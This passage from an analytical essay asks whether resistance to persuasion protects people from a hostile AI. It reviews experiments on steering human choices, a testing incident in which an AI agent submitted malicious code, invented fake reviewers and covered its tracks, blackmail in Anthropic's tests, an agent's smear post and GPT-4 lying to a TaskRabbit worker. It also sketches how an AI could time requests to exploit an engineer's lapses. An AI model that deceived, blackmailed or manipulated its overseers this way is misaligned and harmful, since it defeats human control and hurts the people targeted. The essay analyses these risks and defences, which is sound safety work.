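A hundred routes are unlikely to be independent, though, because many of them would need the same things. Suppose the four other routes at 0.10 all depend on whether the company is careless about security, so that they all work or all fail together. Their combined chance is then 10% instead of 34%. If persuasion is still independent of them, her resistance lowers the total from 37% to 10%, so it helps much more than before. If the AI could persuade her in every case where the other routes would work, the total would fall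 from 30% to 10%.

Dependence can also work against her. An AI that gives up on persuading her may spend the time it saves on the other routes. If that raises each of their chances from 0.10 to 0.15, the AI's overall chance of success is 48%, and her perfect resistance to persuasion has lowered that chance by only 6 percentage points.

If the company would switch the AI off after one failed attempt, the AI should pick its best route. Her resistance then lowers its chance of success from 30% to 10%, or to 1% if the other routes are weak. She does best if the AI doesn't know she can't be persuaded, because it may waste its only attempt trying to persuade her, so people who refuse to be persuaded have a reason to keep quiet about it.

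### When every route needs her consent

Suppose instead that the valves can't take remote commands until the engineer fits a part that only she has. Nobody else could fit or replace it, and she would always know what she was doing. The AI then can't operate the valves remotely without her consent, and if she never gives it, the AI has no chance of doing so, however capable it is. The objector is completely right about cases like this, which include the AI-box game.

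Even here she needs the firmer policy of never fitting the part for any reason, including threats and bribes, and she has to keep to it every time. If she refused 99% of the time and the attempts were independent, the AI would have a 63% chance of getting at least one yes in a hundred attempts. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since someone who has refused fifty times is probably the kind of person who will refuse again. The quiz takers who caught Claude out also became harder to sway. But the AI can keep asking after she refuses, and if she agrees even once, the company may be unable to undo it.

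So how much her refusal protects depends partly on the company. If the company gives three other people the power to connect the valves, her refusal protects much less, even though she is just as stubborn.

### Believing oneself immune

Some critics of the objector go further and argue that "nobody could ever persuade me" is exactly what a hostile AI would want someone to believe. If the engineer is sure nothing the AI writes could sway her, she has little reason to keep their conversations short, have a colleague read them, or stop when she is tired. The AI might lead her to this belief by letting her resist. It could make a clumsy request so that she turns it down, feels she has won, and talks to it less carefully the next day. If someone warned her that this suited the AI, she could reply that it had obviously been arguing for the opposite.

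Her belief that the AI can't persuade her could be true and still harm her, if she concludes that it is safe to talk to it. From long conversations, the AI could learn who her manager is, when he is on leave and how he words his emails, which is what it needs to forge an order from him. In the example with the other routes at 0.10, perfect resistance lowered the AI's chance from 54% to 34%. If her confidence made her careless enough to raise each of those routes to about 0.18, the chance would be back at 54%. With the other routes at 0.01, she would have to be far more careless, letting each of them rise above 0.09, before she was worse off than someone with no special resistance.

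The argument depends on confidence making people careless. This is plausible, but someone can be confident that they won't be persuaded and still lock the office door. The experiments on warnings don't settle whether confidence has this effect. Orchinik and Rand showed that telling people about the danger made them harder to sway, but did not measure whether anyone had felt immune beforehand. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, the training improved people's AI literacy and made them less susceptible, but their own ratings of their literacy did not account for the protection. This suggests that how much people think they know about AI is a poor guide to how safe they are, but it doesn't show that thinking highly of themselves makes them less safe.

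The claim probably can't be refuted when critics apply it to one person. If the engineer says she is immune, a critic can reply that the AI led her to think so. If she says she is vulnerable and switches the AI off, the critic can reply that the AI led her to do that too. The same suspicion would fall on any conclusion anyone reached after talking to such an AI, so it gives no special reason to doubt this one.

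Critics' claim that people who believe they are immune to persuasion are more vulnerable to it can be tested on people in general. Researchers could give participants a sham test, tell a random half that they are unusually hard to persuade, and then have everyone talk to an AI that is trying to get their money. Participants would decide how long to talk and whether to pay for a second opinion. If those who believed themselves immune talked no longer than the others, bought as many second opinions and lost no more money, the claim would be wrong about people dealing with that AI. A critic could still say that a superintelligence would gain more from each extra hour of conversation, but he would no longer have evidence that people talk longer because they believe themselves immune.

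## Influence that works below deliberate judgement

An AI could also affect what people do through the timing of its requests, the order in which it presents things, or the words it suggests to finish their sentences. A person may then have no argument to reject. Experiments since 2020 show that programs can find influences like these. Most have been weak so far, and people disagree about whether they will stay weak.

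### How an AI could learn what moves someone

Suppose the water company's AI sends maintenance jobs to the engineer for approval, and is trying to get one approved that would let the valves accept remote commands. It could do so as follows.

1. It records how she responded to past requests, including when they arrived, how many came together and whether she opened the attachments.
2. It fits a model that predicts what she will do next from what she has seen so far.
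3. It tries different sequences of requests on the model and picks the one most likely to end with her approving the job.
4. It sends her that sequence.
5. It records what she does, and uses this to choose what to send next.

The model might show that she reads the first few requests in a batch closely and skims the rest when her shift is about to end. The AI would then put the valve job ninth in a batch of ten, at ten to six. This counts as manipulation because it exploits a lapse in her judgement, even though the AI has given her no reason to approve the job. If she catches it, the AI can try something else unless someone switches it off.

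In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a system that works this way. Their model of a person is a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. At each turn, it assigns a probability π(*a*) to every action *a* that the person might take. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log π(*a*) over the actions that real people took. An action adds 0.11 to the sum if the network gave it a 90% probability and 2.3 if the network gave it 10%, so minimising the sum makes the predictions more accurate.

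A second program, the adversary, then practises on this model. It learns by trial and error which inputs earn it the highest total score over the whole task. For example, it might score a point each time the model makes the choice the researchers want. Because only the total counts, the adversary can learn to give up points early to gain more later. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it unfeasible to train the adversary directly on people, because people respond slowly and the training takes many attempts.

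### Steering simple choices

In the first experiment, 157 people recruited online chose repeatedly between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had earned a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. The adversary tried to get people to choose one of the squares, the target, by deciding before each choice which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply give the target more. Its model came from the choices of 484 other people who had played without an adversary.

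People chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations, the adversary produced this bias by first rewarding target choices. Once a player had settled on the target, it put rewards on the other square, where the player would miss them. If the player strayed, it rewarded target choices more often for a while. One simulated player tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits.

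The second experiment tested attention. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and received no information about how each player was responding. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It put more of the rare symbols near the end, where earlier players had made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players couldn't get by with staying alert for only a short stretch. An engineer approving a long run of routine requests has a similar task.

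The third experiment was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could send some to a partner. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the adversary, playing the partner, chose how much to return. The version trained to make as much money as possible played 209 people. It repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, played 155 people and narrowed the gap, so the method can also steer people towards a fair result.

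Dezfouli and colleagues measured what people did but not how much they noticed. Players in the trust game almost certainly noticed the shrinking repayments, but players choosing between squares could not see the rewards they had missed.

Researchers later held a competition on the same kind of two-way choice, with 25 rewards on each side and 100 choices per player. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their entry won, with players choosing the target side 69.8% of the time. They designed it on the hunch that people like regularity. It paid out on the target side in a pattern that players could follow, gradually lengthened the gaps between rewards, and broke off the pattern when a player tried the other side.

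The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes instead that engineering choices with quantitative models worked best. The disagreement matters because an AI would need much less data about people if a rough idea of what they like works as well as a detailed model.

People still seemed to be reasoning in these tasks. The players in the competition saw only true results, and on average the target side had rewarded them more often when they tried it. They drew a sensible conclusion from a sample that the program had arranged. Being good at spotting bad arguments wouldn't have helped them, because the program didn't use arguments.

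Players could still have protected themselves by deciding to alternate between the two sides whatever happened. The program couldn't have steered them then, even if they knew none of its tricks. Among those who faced the winning entry, the players who split their choices fairly evenly found about 28 rewards, and the others found about 25. The influence therefore cost a typical player about three cents, which may also explain why people didn't guard against it more carefully.

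### Changes to a picture that look like noise

Image-recognition networks can mistake a bear for a truck after someone slightly alters the picture's pixels. Researchers make such pictures by searching for small changes that raise the network's confidence in the wrong answer. People still see a bear, perhaps with a little visual noise, so the changes seemed to have no effect on them.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle image alterations designed to mislead neural networks also affect people slightly. In the first experiment, 38 people saw altered pictures very briefly and chose between two labels. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the researchers added the same alteration upside down, which keeps the amount of noise the same but removes most of its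 effect on networks.

Three further experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 people, used smaller changes and no time limit. In the last one, people saw two nearly identical copies of a picture. The researchers had altered the copies so that networks would rate one as more like a cat, for example, and the other as more like a truck. People had to say which copy looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette. When the researchers asked about trucks instead, answers shifted towards the other copy, so people weren't just picking whichever copy looked more distorted.

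The smallest changes moved each pixel by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. With these changes, people chose the expected copy 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger changes influenced people's choices more, but people still made few mistakes when asked directly what a picture showed. The effect appears only when people have almost no other basis for choosing.

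An earlier critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that people agree only weakly with neural networks about such images, and that the agreement depends on which images and answers the experimenters choose. Veerabadran and colleagues partly answered this by using subtler changes and several kinds of comparison. They didn't test whether similar changes could make a politician look more trustworthy, which would matter much more than making an omelette look like a cat.

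The researchers designed these pictures using neural networks, without feedback from anyone who would see them. An AI could therefore develop some kinds of influence by testing them on neural networks, then use them on a person it has never met, though they would affect the person much less than the networks.

### Suggestions that finish a sentence

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant, biased for or against social media, that suggested ways to continue their sentences. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with its position, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

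Two further experiments followed, with 2,582 people in total. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) found in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* that people's attitudes moved towards the AI's position, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Most were unaware that its suggestions were biased. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the issues included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and whether felons should be allowed to vote.

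*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a second-hand summary from Particle.news, gives the only figure here for the size of the shift, about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It also reports that people's views moved even when they didn't accept the suggested text, and that warnings made no meaningful difference. By contrast, the notice that Orchinik and Rand gave people before a political conversation roughly halved the AI's effect. Warnings may help less when the AI's words appear in the middle of someone's own sentence, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

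A suggested sentence can also contain a reason. If the assistant offers "because it keeps families in touch", the writer may consider the reason and agree with it, which would be persuasion. It would be manipulation if the words influence her because they save effort or feel like her own. The experiments show that people often didn't know they were being steered, but don't establish whether they were persuaded or manipulated in this sense.

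Noticing an influence doesn't always lead people to reject it, either. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judge the writers from their paragraphs. Among other changes, the AI help made writers seem more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them.

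### Telling an AI to manipulate people

Akbulut and colleagues studied open conversation with a modern system, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. About a third read information cards. The rest exchanged at least five messages each with the AI, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told one version of the AI to use particular manipulative tactics. They gave the other version the same goal without asking for those tactics, and told it not to deceive people or make things up.

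In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of replies from the other version. But the version told to manipulate was usually no more successful. On policy, both versions strengthened and reversed people's opinions more often than the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the two. Neither version significantly increased donations.

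The AI had its strongest effects on investment choices. Both versions also made people more likely to stake part of a small bonus on their chosen investments. The version told to manipulate did better than the other at strengthening people's views about investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements. The other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views about supplements.

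People's views tended to change less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are correlations, so they may partly reflect the AI trying harder with people who resisted.

These results give some support to the objector's view that people are good at resisting manipulation. However, the AI was following a list of tactics that experts had named in advance. Nobody trained it on which messages moved these people, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary on its success against a model. The experiments therefore show how well familiar tricks work when an AI uses them, but they may be a poor guide to tricks an AI would find by searching for whatever works.

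### Whether the effects would grow

An objector could accept all of this and still feel safe, because the effects are small and most of them concern choices that people hardly care about. Many need dozens or hundreds of trials to show up. Nobody knows of a picture, sentence or pattern of rewards that reliably makes people do what someone else has chosen, even though advertisers and confidence tricksters have had a strong financial incentive to find one.

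The usual reply is that the experiments give lower bounds on what an AI could do. The adversary in the 2020 experiments was a small program that could do little except move smiley faces, and it interacted with each player in only one short task. Veerabadran and colleagues made their pictures without first testing them on people. An AI with better models, months of observation and control over much of what someone reads should be able to do more.

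The need for repetition also offers limited protection, because people who work with an AI all day give it many chances to influence them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer after each judgement. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

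But we can't infer from a lower bound how far above it the true value is. The reply assumes that the experiments found weak effects because the optimisers were weak, rather than because people are hard to steer this way. It also assumes that an influence on choices people don't care about can grow to affect the ones that matter to them.

Some arithmetic helps in judging the second assumption. Moving someone from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds of the choice by 2.33. Suppose the same push multiplied the odds of any other act by the same amount. If the engineer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of handing over the valves, the push would raise it to about 1 in 430. Bringing her to an even chance would take about eight such pushes, assuming none weakened the next. Real influences may not combine like this, but the example shows how a push that has a large effect on a toss-up can have a negligible effect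 on something a person is determined not to do.

Small effects could matter more where a person is already making mistakes. If the engineer wrongly approves 10% of dangerous requests and clever timing raises this to 12%, an AI with ten independent attempts would raise its chance of getting at least one approved from 65% to 72%. Most of that danger comes from her ordinary errors, so having a second person check the requests would help more than training her to notice the timing.

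Some evidence indicates that better optimisers have larger effects. Veerabadran and colleagues had 396 people compare pictures made with two types of network. People more often chose the pictures made with the newer type, which relies more on shape, as human vision does. This suggests that a closer model of human vision produces more effective changes, although a separate comparison found no clear difference between the two types.

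Results from the choice task suggest the opposite. The adversary reached 70% in 2020, and the entry that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe as the best in a competition reached 69.8%. This may be because the task leaves little room for improvement. With equal rewards on both sides, the 2020 adversary reached only 76.4% even against the model it had practised on. So we can't infer from this plateau how well an AI would do if it could choose its own means.

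Published effects can also be too large, so they are not always a minimum for what a more capable AI could achieve. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of nudges, such as default settings, that found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for the tendency to publish successes, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

A much more capable AI would probably beat these results, because the programs were so limited. I'd be surprised if the improvement were enough to control a resolute person, but the experiments don't show whether I'm right, since none of them tested a strong optimiser over a long period on someone with something serious to lose.

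### How far a brain resembles insecure software

People who think the effects could grow very large often compare the brain to insecure software. A program can work well for years on ordinary inputs and then fail on one its makers never considered. The brain also responds to inputs in regular ways, and nobody designed it to withstand an adversary that searches for its weak points. The experiments support part of this comparison, because the adversary in the choice task misled people by exploiting the normal way they learn from rewards.

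The comparison also holds in that an attack has to fit its target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary on human data and another on a simple learning program. Each got its own kind of target to make the desired choice more than 70% of the time. When the researchers swapped the adversaries, the rates fell to 55.2% against the simple program and 58.1% against the model of human players.

However, an attacker who has a copy of some software can study the software itself, whereas an AI can't copy the engineer and has to work with a model of her. Such a model is trained on people's behaviour in ordinary situations, so it is least reliable in the unusual ones an adversary looks for, where there may be no data to show that a prediction is wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues discuss this problem and kept their networks small partly to avoid it. The problem may help explain why their adversary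 did worse against people than against the model, though they suggest that differences between the groups of players may have contributed.

The attacker can also crash his copy a million times and restart it without the owner knowing. The engineer, however, remembers the AI's failed attempts. She may grow suspicious, tell a colleague or stop using the system, so each test on her carries a risk for the AI and changes the person it is testing. An AI with millions of users could partly avoid this problem by trying different approaches on strangers. That would teach it what works on people in general, but it would still have to guess how she differs from them.

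An exploit that works on one copy of a program usually works on every identical copy until someone fixes the flaw. People vary much more. The winning entry in the choice competition steered some players almost completely and others hardly at all. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from Britain and the United States were a poor guide to results in India, which differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons. A person also changes from day to day, so a message that worked on the engineer on Friday evening may fail on Monday morning.

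The worst software flaws let an attacker run any command, but none of these experiments found anything similar in people. The programs made one square more appealing or one mistake more likely, which gave them no general power over the player's decisions.

Software is easier to defend in one respect, though, because a company that finds a flaw can send the same repair to every copy. No update can stop the engineer's attention from fading at the end of a shift, and she may go on making the same mistake after someone has explained it to her. The company would have to change her work instead, for example by never letting valve jobs arrive in a batch or be approved in the last hour of the day.

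## False facts, threats and payments

An engineer who is alert and reasoning well can still open a valve that should stay shut if she has the wrong facts. Suppose her water company's AI invents a reading that shows pressure rising in a main beside a hospital, and the company's manual says to open a relief valve when that happens. She looks up the procedure, confirms which valve it means and opens it, without making any mistake in her reasoning.

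Her carefulness even helps the AI. If she follows the manual 99% of the time, a reading she believes will make her open the valve 99% of the time. A careless colleague who follows it only 80% of the time is harder to steer.

A threat doesn't require her to believe anything false. Suppose the AI threatens to publish something damaging about her unless she connects the valves to its controls. If *L* is the harm she would suffer from publication, *c* is the chance that the AI would carry out its threat, and *Y* is the harm she expects from giving in, then giving in looks less harmful than refusing whenever *cL* is larger than *Y*. A big enough threat outweighs even a very large *Y*. A bribe works the same way, with the payment in place of *cL*.

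Lies may be the most effective of these methods, at least between AI agents. Smith, Guo and colleagues tested whether one AI agent could get others to approve requests they would usually reject. Telling the requesting agent to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 points for telling it to persuade and 6 points for telling it to coerce. People may respond differently, especially to threats, because unlike AI agents they have careers and marriages to lose.

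### The July 2026 tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack by setting them exercises on simulated networks. The models work as agents, taking many steps on a computer without a person directing each one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at such exercises, and in 10 of those attempts an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

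In the most serious run, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. When its first methods failed, it wrongly concluded that a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was part of the exercise. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. Mythos 5 researched the maintainers and proposed a change containing malicious code. When someone publicly questioned the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

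It also invented people to vouch for the code. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* describes one fake account that claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another that thanked the first for its independent review. If an honest reviewer always approves clean code and misses malicious code one time in five, then by Bayes' rule that reviewer's approval should multiply the odds that the code is clean by five. Approval from an account run by the code's author should leave the odds unchanged. A maintainer who took the account for an independent reviewer would therefore have had good reason to trust the code more.

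The maintainer refused anyway. The agent had also sent other people messages and files to try to get them or their AI programming tools to run malicious code, and had left instructions where other AI systems might follow them. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

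AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive to find out the most the models could do. It gave the agents open internet access, did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, mistakes in AISI's instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

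The case supports premise 1 of the argument about refusal better than premise 4. Persuasion was only one route, and the agent moved on to false witnesses, other people and other machines without anyone suggesting them. But premise 4 is that a highly capable optimiser can find an open route and use it successfully, and this agent failed against people doing ordinary checks. The maintainer's firmness helped because the attack needed their approval.

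A few failures don't show that such attacks usually fail. Even if all 19 actions had been independent attempts and all had failed, a true success rate of up to about 15% per attempt would fit the record at the usual 95% confidence level. Most of them belonged to a single effort by one agent, so they are weaker evidence than 19 independent attempts would be. AISI calls the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases, because it depended on people being vigilant. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the agent's session ran out of time after the maintainer's second refusal, so nobody knows what it would have tried next.

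### Whether the agent would stop if it knew

AISI's researchers tested whether the agent would leave the maintainer alone once it understood that they were a real person, by replaying the incident with simulated websites and people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the record just before the agent submitted its code. They then added as many as 16 statements to the summary the agent used as a memory of its work, indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

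With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued its attack in 25 of 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

The AI often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the exercise. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI programming tool, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its clearly invalid reasons always supported the conclusion that let it carry on, which they describe as a form of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, but lacked the information about its training to confirm this.

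Infobae reports that in Anthropic's own replays, the agent attacked in 83% of cases, but in only 13% when the researchers edited its notes to warn of harm before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, the agent stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added evidence that the developers were real. A company that sets clear limits in advance may prevent most of these attacks, but a target who protests halfway through probably can't rely on being believed.

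Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, in 32%. The other six tried in 8% or fewer, and two of them never did. These figures don't measure how often the attempts would have fooled a real person.

The figures are also hard to interpret because some models seemed to recognise they were being tested. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning described the results it was seeing as fabricated, so it might behave differently with real people. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but suspected much more often that researchers were testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether those models had improved or had only recognised the test.

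When Mythos 5 did not attack, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. For Opus 5, another Anthropic model, the stated reasons were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Practical obstacles can evidently protect people from an agent that would otherwise attack them, though a more capable agent might get past more of these obstacles.

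### Blackmail in an invented company

The July agent relied mainly on lies. The best-known evidence about threats comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at invented companies. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Nobody told the model to threaten him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

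Lynch and colleagues designed the scenario to make blackmail tempting. They acknowledged that they had left the model few ways to avoid being shut down, and had put the affair and the shutdown close together in a small set of emails. They also said that they knew of no such case in real use. In a version where the model first considered whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

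Anthropic has since reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onwards never resort to blackmail in this test. Better training may explain this, but newer models could also have learned about the test from the many articles describing it.

The executive was fictional, so the experiments show how readily a model makes a threat but not whether a person would give in to it. A real executive might have told his wife, called the company's lawyers or shut the model down immediately. Or he might have cancelled the shutdown without accepting any argument for keeping the model running.

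### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026 he rejected a change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then looked into his background and published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh gave his side in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

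The agent later posted an apology. The anonymous person who had set it running came forward and denied telling it to write the attack. Outsiders can't easily check this, so it is unclear how far the agent acted by itself.

The agent attacked Shambaugh for refusing but hadn't threatened to do so beforehand, so this wasn't quite coercion under Nozick's conditions. But the next maintainer to hear from such an agent may remember the attack and feel threatened even if the agent makes no threat.

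Shambaugh protected the project by refusing the change, but this did not protect him from the agent's post, which was addressed to other people. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. He also worried that an employer's AI might find the post while assessing him for a job. He thought the attack put little pressure on him, but that a similar one could work on someone with more to hide.

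### Paying someone else

An AI trying to get the valves connected could offer the engineer money, but it would do better to look for the person who would connect them for the least money. That might be a colleague with the same permissions or a contractor who visits twice a year. If the engineer would refuse a million pounds but the contractor would accept five thousand, her refusal would not protect the company.

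An AI can pay someone for help without that person knowing what the payment is for. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, testers asked the model to get past a puzzle that websites use to keep out computer programs. The model hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, with a researcher using the site on its behalf. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle as an ordinary small job for a fee.

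Paying people carries risks for the AI too. It needs money and a way to send it, and anyone who recognises an offer as a bribe can report it. Splitting a job into small, innocent-looking parts makes the bribe harder to recognise, but not every job can be divided like this, because some parts, such as connecting the valves, will probably look suspicious to the person doing them.

### Defences that fit the method

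The natural defence against a false fact is to check it against something the AI can't alter. The engineer could read a gauge on the pipe itself, or phone her manager on a number she had before the request arrived. Maintainers can examine the code directly, so it matters less who has vouched for it.

Checking with a second source fails if that source depends on the first. If a gauge sends its reading through the AI, she is still relying on the AI, and a manager may have heard the same false report. Checking also takes time. If she checks half of all requests and each check catches 90% of false ones, 55% of the false ones still get through. She would do better to check every request that could do serious damage and skip the trivial ones. An AI could then make a harmful request look trivial, or invent an emergency that leaves no time to check. She could insist on checking even then, but that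 would delay her response to real emergencies.

People also check only what they think might be false. Opening code in isolation limits the damage from a wrong judgement, but this too depends on someone suspecting the code.

Checking facts doesn't help against a threat, because the threat may be true. The usual advice is to have a known policy of refusing all demands backed by threats. Suppose the AI values control of the valves at 100 units, would lose 5 units if its threat exposed it, and has a chance *y* of making her give in. Threatening her is worth it only if 100*y* is more than 5. To be deterred, the AI therefore has to expect her to give in less than 5% of the time, so a policy that she would keep nine times out of ten isn't enough.

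A policy also doesn't deter an AI that hasn't heard of it, doesn't believe it or doesn't weigh the consequences of being exposed. The July agent kept going after someone had challenged it in public, so it may not have weighed those consequences in the way the calculation assumes. If the AI threatens her anyway, she has to bear the harm or break the policy. Few people would keep to it if the AI threatened someone's life, and it isn't obvious that they should.

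Her employer can make this easier by promising to support staff who report threats, so she has less to lose. It can also require a second person's approval before anyone connects the valves, so she couldn't meet the demand alone. Then the AI would have to threaten both of them, or threaten one and deceive the other.

A second approval also makes bribery harder, since the AI has to bribe two people and either may report it. Companies can reward people who report bribes. But these measures work only when people can tell they are being bribed. The TaskRabbit worker, for example, had no reason to report a customer who wanted help with a puzzle.

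## Reaching the result without the person's decision

When an AI lies to the engineer, threatens her or offers her money, it still needs her to do something, so her refusal can stop it. If it can get the valves connected without her, her honesty and courage make no difference.

One way to measure this is to compare the AI's chance of getting the valves if she agrees with its chance if she refuses. If only she can connect them, the AI succeeds when she agrees and fails when she refuses, so her decision changes its chance by 100 percentage points.

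Suppose instead that 20 people can each connect the valves alone, and that the AI has an independent 5% chance of persuading each of them (these figures are invented). If she refuses, the AI still has a 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, chance of persuading at least one of the other 19. If she agrees, it succeeds for certain, so her decision now makes a difference of 38 percentage points. But she was unlikely to agree anyway, so making her immune to persuasion lowers the AI's overall chance only from 64% to 62%.

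In a third arrangement, the manufacturer can connect the valves from its own offices without asking anyone at the water company. The AI's chance of succeeding through the manufacturer is therefore the same whether she would agree or refuse.

She may not know which of these arrangements she works under. Most people know what they can approve, but few have a list of everyone else who can approve the same thing. People can also easily mistake a shared permission for a veto. If the company needed all 20 people to agree, any one of them could stop the AI by refusing. If it needs only one, any of them can approve on the company's behalf, even after another has refused.

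### Crimes in which nobody asks the victim

A SIM is the chip that links a phone to a number. In SIM-swap fraud, a criminal gets a phone company to move a customer's number to a phone the criminal controls. The criminal then receives the customer's calls and texts, including the security codes that many banks send. This can happen while the customer is asleep. EPIC, an American privacy group, points out that the fraud can't succeed without help from someone who works for the phone company or acts as its agent.

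The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public about internet crime, defines SIM swapping as trickery "against mobile service providers". It counts 971 complaints in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. Both figures were much higher in 2021, at 1,611 complaints and more than $68 million, according to Security Boulevard's *FCC Warns Carriers to Protect Customers Against SIM Swaps* (2023).

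Britain has seen the opposite trend. In *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), the fraud-prevention body Cifas reports that unauthorised SIM swaps rose by 402% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) gives the new total as 4,109, which implies roughly 800 a year earlier. Cifas relies on cases filed by its members, so some of the rise may come from better reporting.

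After losing cryptocurrency to a SIM swap in 2017, the American investor Michael Terpin went to his phone company, AT&T, to prevent another. AT&T gave him a longer security code and put a prominent warning on his file. In 2018 a thief bribed an employee of a shop that sold AT&T's services, and the employee got round both measures. The thief used Terpin's number to get into his online accounts and stole cryptocurrency that Terpin values at $24 million. In *Terpin v. AT&T Mobility* (2025), a federal court in California treated these events as undisputed but did not finally decide whether AT&T must pay him.

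Terpin had in effect said no in advance, but this made no difference because the thief never needed him to change his mind. His habits did affect the outcome, and he could have protected himself better. According to the order, the thief knew that Terpin's email account lacked a second login check.

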